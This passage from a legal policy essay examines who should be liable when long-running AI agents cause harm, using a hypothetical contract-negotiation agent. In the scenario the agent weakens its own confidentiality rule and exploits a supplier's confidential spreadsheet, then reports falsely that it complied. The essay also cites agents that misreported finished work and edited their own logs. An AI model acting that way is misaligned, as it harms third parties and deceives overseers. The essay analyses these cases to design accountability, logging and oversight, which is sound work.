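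Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. They read a short story alone, heard no opposing lawyers, and answered within minutes. A jury hears both sides' descriptions. If the bank's lawyer says "the system rejected her", the applicant's lawyer will say "the bank rejected her". The judge then explains the law, and the jurors discuss the case. Any of these steps could weaken the effect of wording, though discussion could also strengthen it if most jurors start with the same impression.

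The experiments also vary the description of the facts, whereas legislatures control the wording of the rule. A study of drafting should keep the evidence the same and change only the judge's instructions. One group might decide whether "the system made a decision about the applicant", and the other whether "the bank made a decision about the applicant using the system". The two instructions would need the same legal meaning, or the study would only show that different laws produce different verdicts.

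A convincing study would use people eligible for jury service, a filmed trial with lawyers on both sides, and group deliberation. It would cover several kinds of case, because the Croatian results suggest that testing one story is not enough. It would also record damages and each defendant's share of fault, because the wording might change how much the bank and the developer each pay without changing whether the applicant wins.

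Such a study would be expensive. If the applicant won 60% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other, a researcher would need about 385 juries for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With six people on each jury, that is more than 4,600 participants. A smaller effect, closer to Brookings's expectation that precise wording helps only "at the margin", would require many more.

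Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tried to simulate a jury with language models in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, but encountered refusals and implausible jurors. Testing judges, who decide most civil claims alone in countries such as England, would be more practical. Each judge could rule on several written cases with different wordings, so researchers would need far fewer people and no deliberation. The results would be of little use for understanding American juries, but would show whether legal training protects a reader from the effect.

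## Drafting for AI agents that work for days or weeks

Most disputes so far concern a single event, such as a score, a letter or a crash. An AI agent that works for weeks may take thousands of steps and change as it works. A legislature that wants somebody to be responsible for the result needs wording that still applies after those steps and changes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, largely in software, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several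 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might finish in a few hours.

An AI agent can still run for weeks, because a long job may consist of many short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Renegotiating 60 contracts is one such job, with days of waiting for replies in between. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that ran around the clock, though people prompted most of what the agents did.

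An AI agent can run for a long time without working reliably. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a company may use a particular document also takes judgment.

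### Three weeks of negotiation

Suppose a biscuit company with 200 employees buys an AI agent from a software company, which built it on a model that a third company trained and runs. The purchasing manager tells the agent to renegotiate 60 supply contracts in three weeks and cut their total cost by 8%. She gives it access to the purchasing mailbox and permission to agree new prices. She reads a summary every Friday but doesn't check individual steps.

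- On day 2, the AI agent starts five more AI agents, one for each type of supply, which all work from its notes.
- On day 6, the notes have grown too long, so the AI agent condenses them. They include a rule from the software company: "Do not use other companies' confidential documents." The shorter version reads "Do not send confidential documents outside the company."
- On day 11, the model company replaces the model with a newer version. The software company accepts updates automatically, and nobody tells the biscuit company.
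- On day 15, the AI agent for packaging finds a spreadsheet in the mailbox that sets out a carton supplier's costs and has "confidential" at the top. The supplier had attached it to an invoice by mistake months earlier, and nobody at the biscuit company had opened it. The AI agent calculates that the supplier could charge 11% less and still break even, and demands exactly that. The supplier is afraid of losing the customer and accepts.

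Friday's summary lists the new price and adds that the AI agents have followed the confidentiality rules. This is realistic, since in several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, AI agents reported finishing work they had not done. Two months later, the supplier notices that one of the emails included its glue cost, to a tenth of a penny. The new price will cost the supplier £240,000 over two years.

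The supplier and the biscuit company have no confidentiality agreement. In English law, a company that receives a document by mistake can be liable for misusing it, but generally only if it knew or should have known that the document was confidential. No person at the biscuit company knew that the spreadsheet existed.

### Seven possible clauses

A legislature might add any of these clauses to the existing law:

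- "Decision" trigger: a deployer must justify any decision that an AI system makes about another business, or pay for the loss.
- Operational verbs: the deployer has the same duty whenever an AI system ranks, scores or classifies another business.
- Deeming clause: whatever an AI agent does counts as the deployer's act, much as Australian statutes treat a program's decision as the minister's.
- Bar on the autonomy defence: no defendant may plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as under California's AB 316.
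- Vicarious liability: a deployer is liable for an AI agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's.
- Responsible operator: one named company is liable if an AI agent, or any AI agent that it starts, does something that would be unlawful for a person with the same information. That company can recover the money from others at fault.
- Product liability: whoever makes a defective AI agent must pay for the harm, however careful the maker was.

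The table shows how each clause would work for the carton supplier.

| Clause | Does it identify a defendant? | Does it work if no person knew? | Does it divide responsibility? | Does it survive changes during the run? | Can the supplier prove its case from records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decision" trigger | Only by naming the deployer separately | Disputed | No | Yes | With difficulty |
| Operational verbs | Only by naming the deployer separately | Yes | No | Poorly | Yes, for listed actions |
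| Deeming clause | The deployer | For acts, not for knowledge | No | Yes | Yes, for acts |
| Bar on the autonomy defence | No | No | Leaves existing rules in place | Yes | No help |
| Vicarious liability | The deployer | Mostly | No | Probably | Mostly |
| Responsible operator | The operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with good logs |
| Product liability | The software company, perhaps the model company | Yes | Only among makers | Doubtful | With difficulty |

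The word "decision" would cause the most argument. The supplier would say that the AI agent made a decision when it used the spreadsheet. The biscuit company would answer that this was only a step towards an offer, and that the supplier itself decided to accept. The company could also cite Pintarich's case, in which the Australian majority held that a decision requires a mental process.

Operational verbs avoid that argument, but "rank" and "score" don't describe what happened when the AI agent opened a file, calculated a cost and sent an email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a legislature could list verbs for each. It would still be guessing what AI agents will do next year, or after an update on day 11. Verbs like "open" and "send" match events that a computer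 can record, so they would be more useful in a rule about what to log than in a rule about who pays.

Barring the autonomy defence hardly affects this case, because the biscuit company can make its best argument, that nobody there knew about the spreadsheet, without mentioning autonomy.

A rule that the deployer pays for all harm would go too far, because every successful negotiation costs the other side money. To distinguish hard bargaining from wrongdoing, the operator clause refers to conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it.

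### Whose knowledge counts

The deeming clause makes the demand for an 11% cut the biscuit company's act, but the supplier must still show what the company knew or should have known. The legislature could add that a deployer is treated as knowing whatever its AI agents have read. That seems too harsh, because six AI agents might open 40,000 documents in three weeks, and a court could hold the company to a warning in any of them. A fairer version would cover only documents that an AI agent used for the act in question. The supplier would then succeed, because the AI agent set the price using a spreadsheet marked "confidential" at the top.

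Vicarious liability leads to the same result with less drafting. A human buyer who used the spreadsheet would have seen the heading, so a court could find that an employee in the AI agent's position should have known. But the comparison with an employee also lets the biscuit company argue that by day 15 the "employee" was no longer the one it had engaged, since two other companies had replaced the model without asking. This argument would probably fail, because a temporary worker whom an agency sends as a replacement is still doing the client's work. Under a deeming clause, the company couldn't make the argument.

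The operator clause does best in the table partly because it is the longest. If the legislature added the same standard of conduct to the deeming clause, the supplier would do about equally well under either clause. The clauses differ mainly in what happens afterwards between the three companies.

Suppose the biscuit company is the operator and pays the supplier £240,000. The biscuit company was careless to give the AI agents a whole mailbox. But the software company sold a product that could rewrite its own safety rules, and it didn't test a new model before letting it take over. A judge might put 60% of the fault on the software company, which would then owe the biscuit company £144,000. The model company might owe nothing if its update was an ordinary improvement.

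Without a statutory right of recovery, the biscuit company would have to rely on its contract with the software company. That contract might cap the software company's liability at a year's fees, perhaps £15,000. The legislature would therefore also need to limit such caps, at least in standard contracts with smaller customers.

The law would also need to specify who the operator is if no company has volunteered for the role. The deployer is the obvious default, because it chose the task and granted the access. Britain gives the equivalent role for self-driving cars to the manufacturer or software developer, but a car's owner, unlike an AI agent's deployer, doesn't write its instructions.

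### Which change caused the harm?

The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help the carton supplier, because the supplier is a company and its loss is purely financial. Even under a broader product liability law, the supplier would have to identify a defect in an AI agent that had changed twice since the biscuit company bought it. The agent originally had a sensible rule about confidential documents and ran on an older model. By day 15, it no longer had that rule and ran on a newer model.

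An engineer could look for the cause by rerunning day 15 with the original and the condensed notes, each on the old and the new model. Outputs vary, so she would need perhaps twenty runs of each combination. If, on both models, the AI agent used the spreadsheet in one run out of twenty with the original notes but in fourteen with the condensed ones, condensing the notes was probably the cause. The supplier could then argue that an AI agent able to weaken its own safety rules is defective.

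If the new model made the difference instead, the supplier would have to decide whether to sue the model company for supplying it or the software company for adopting it without testing it. The experiment may be impossible, because the AI agent overwrote its original notes and the model company may have withdrawn the old model.

Under the deeming and operator clauses, the supplier doesn't need to know which change mattered. The companies may still need the experiment to split the cost among themselves, but they have better access to the evidence and more money for engineers than the supplier does.

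### What regulators say about AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched what it calls the first framework for deploying AI agents responsibly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the digital development ministry (MDDI), stresses that "humans are ultimately accountable". The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do, as Conventus Law points out.

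The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is full of agentive language. It describes the language model as the "brain" that an AI agent uses to make decisions, and says that AI agents may "act autonomously". But it also states that the organisations that deploy AI agents and the people who oversee them "remain accountable for the agents' actions", so readers are unlikely to conclude that the software is accountable.

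The word "humans" is less helpful than it sounds, though, because a company could use it to blame the purchasing manager. She was the human closest to the spreadsheet and read a false summary on a Friday, but the company's directors chose the system and she had no means of checking it. The term "the deployer" is better for the supplier because it refers to a company that can pay.

IMDA also maps the supply chain, which includes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, the companies that build the AI agent, deployers and end users. It advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for what. This is sensible for the biscuit company but does not help the carton supplier, which has no contract with the software or model company.

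IMDA's more practical advice is to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, and when an AI agent does something unusual. But the biscuit company's AI agents might send a hundred emails a day, and someone who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. To detect this problem, IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the AI agent. Requiring human approval for any cut above, say, 8% would have held the email on day 15 for review, though the manager might still have approved it without asking where the figure came from.

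IMDA also prefers technical limits to written instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, it warns that an AI agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. This happened on day 6. If the biscuit company had blocked the AI agents from opening old attachments, rewriting the notes would have made no difference. A court deciding whether the company took reasonable care could take the guidance into account even though it is voluntary.

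The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations "remain responsible" for the data protection compliance of AI agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the report isn't formal guidance, and in it the ICO suggests defining such systems partly by their likely ability to "plan, reason, take actions and learn". As in Singapore, the regulator uses agentive verbs for the software and holds organisations responsible.

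In October, the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). His statement resembles AB 316 but is not a statute, and it covers only duties that data protection law already imposes. The ICO couldn't help with the carton supplier's spreadsheet, because the supplier's glue costs are not personal data.

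The ICO has not settled how those duties divide along the supply chain. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's advice to businesses, states that responsibility lies with the business using the tool and "for the most part" not with the company that built it. The ICO's January report is more cautious, and lists the question of who is a controller and who is a processor (which only follows the controller's instructions) among the new risks. The biscuit company chose the purpose, but the software company's design largely determined how the AI agents would search the mailbox, so it would be hard to say that the software company only followed instructions.

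The ICO asked for evidence on this and other questions by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. A week before the deadline, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement, so the biscuit company's AI agents would easily qualify as AI systems. But most of the Act's duties on deployers, including the duty to keep logs, apply only to listed high-risk uses, which don't include negotiating supply contracts.

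### Finding the company behind an AI agent

The carton supplier knew whom to complain to because the emails came from the biscuit company's address, but Hugging Face did not know whose models had broken into its systems until OpenAI told the public. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, responded to that break-in with the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the AI agents on their networks, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

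The bill would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying AI agents securely. The standards would cover continuous checks on what agents do, tests of their security and reliability, and tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of all their AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

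The bill wouldn't make anyone liable, at least as Axios describes it. It could still influence liability, because a claimant's lawyer would ask why a company had ignored a published federal standard. The biscuit company's inventory would list the six AI agents, but an outsider who receives a strange message can't search a private list, so each agent needs to carry an identifier that the outsider can trace.

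IMDA recommends that every AI agent have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a human user, a department or "a supervising agent", and that the deployer record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. The last option is risky for liability because the AI agent for packaging could be tied to the AI agent that started it, which doesn't help the supplier unless the chain ends with a person or company. A statute should require every chain to end with one. It could also let each new AI agent inherit the operator's identifier, so that nobody has to register an AI agent that exists for only nine days.

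Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose an independent register that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would then check each act against machine-readable contracts and laws before it happened, and could withdraw an AI agent's authority.

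The register is worth considering by itself. The automatic legal checks are much more ambitious, because they would have to detect that a particular use of a spreadsheet was unlawful. A simple check might block any file with "confidential" at the top, but it would also block many that the biscuit company is entitled to use, such as its own contracts. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among the open questions.

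A register also works only if operators register honestly. Criminals won't register their AI agents, and a company could limit its liability by naming a subsidiary with £100 in the bank as operator. Compulsory insurance would cover claims that the subsidiary couldn't pay. Shops and suppliers could put pressure on operators to register by refusing to deal with unregistered AI agents.

### Logs that an AI agent can't rewrite

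To prove its case under the operator clause, the supplier needs a record showing that an AI agent opened the spreadsheet and used it to set a price. To divide the bill, the companies also need each version of the notes, the instructions to each new AI agent, and the date of the model update. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a similar chain of records from the source data to the final effect, with an entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another.

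An AI agent's own notes are poor evidence. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the AI agents could edit their own memory and operating instructions. They could also modify the daily logs, to which the system was only meant to add entries. A log is useful as evidence when a separate program keeps it and the AI agent has no permission to change it. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO's requests for evidence include "tamper-evident" logs and six-part identifiers for AI agents.

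A company can make a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a short code that the computer calculates from the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches it. An outside party must hold a copy of the latest code, or the company could recalculate the whole chain. If the copy still matches, nobody has changed the entries it covers since the outside party received it, but the log may not have been complete in the first place.

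A complete log might also create a confidentiality problem, because it would contain copies of 60 suppliers' documents. The company could instead store a code calculated from each document. The carton supplier could calculate the code for its own spreadsheet and check whether it matched the one in the log, but a hacker who stole the log could not use the code to learn what the spreadsheet said about glue.

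The records are also scattered across companies. The software company probably has the list of files that the AI agents opened, the biscuit company has the emails, and only the model company may know exactly what it changed on day 11. The operator should have to collect and keep the records it needs from the others. An operator would otherwise be safer in court without an incriminating log, so if it can't produce the log, the court could presume that the AI agent did what the supplier alleges. European courts can similarly presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

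### Is this too much to ask of deployers?

Small firms have the strongest complaint. IMDA describes the practices of companies that include Singapore's second-largest bank by assets and a drug maker with 75,000 employees, and its model for dividing the work assumes separate product and cybersecurity teams. A café with twelve staff that uses an AI agent to order milk has neither team and can't negotiate with a software company about logs.

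A legislature could make the software company the operator if the customer is below a certain size. The software company can spread the cost of logging and insurance over thousands of customers by charging each a little more. The café should still pay its share if it caused the problem, for example by telling the AI agent to use any document it could find. Senator Mark Warner's bill might also help small firms. According to Axios, it would have the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents, so the café could at least choose a vetted company.

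Another objection is that heavy liability will deter companies from using AI agents that do more good than harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage use if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. But in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to others.

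Some deterrence is desirable. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, an AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a stranger a £240,000 loss, an average of £12,000 a year. If the deployer has to pay for the harm, it will keep using the agent if doing so saves £300,000 a year, but will stop if it saves only £8,000. It should stop in the second case, because the agent causes more loss on average than it saves. Under negligence the deployer would keep using the agent even then, because it took reasonable care and the stranger bears the loss.

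This calculation assumes that someone can estimate the 5%. If nobody can, insurers may refuse cover or charge far too much, and useful AI agents will go unused. Logs would gradually provide the data for an estimate. Until then, a legislature could cap the operator's liability for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but leave it unlimited for companies that ignored a warning.

Finally, deployers object that they can't see inside the model. The biscuit company wasn't told about the new version and had no way to predict how it would behave. This is a good reason not to require the company to explain the model's internal workings. IMDA suggests that deployers in this position ask for disclosures and logs and, if they don't get them, give the AI agent less to do or less access to sensitive data. The drug maker in its case study confines outside vendors' AI agents to those vendors'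 own platforms by default.

The software company can't see inside the model either, but it can test a new version before switching to it. It could rerun a few hundred old negotiations, some with a confidential document planted in the mailbox, and compare the results. This requires advance notice from the model company, which a small company may not have the bargaining power to get. The legislature could require model companies to announce changes and keep the old version available for a few months, which would also preserve it for any later lawsuit.

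Some harm will occur despite all these precautions, and the operator will then pay for something it could not have foreseen. That is hard on a careful company, but otherwise the loss would stay with the carton supplier, which knew even less about the model and had no say in whether to use it.
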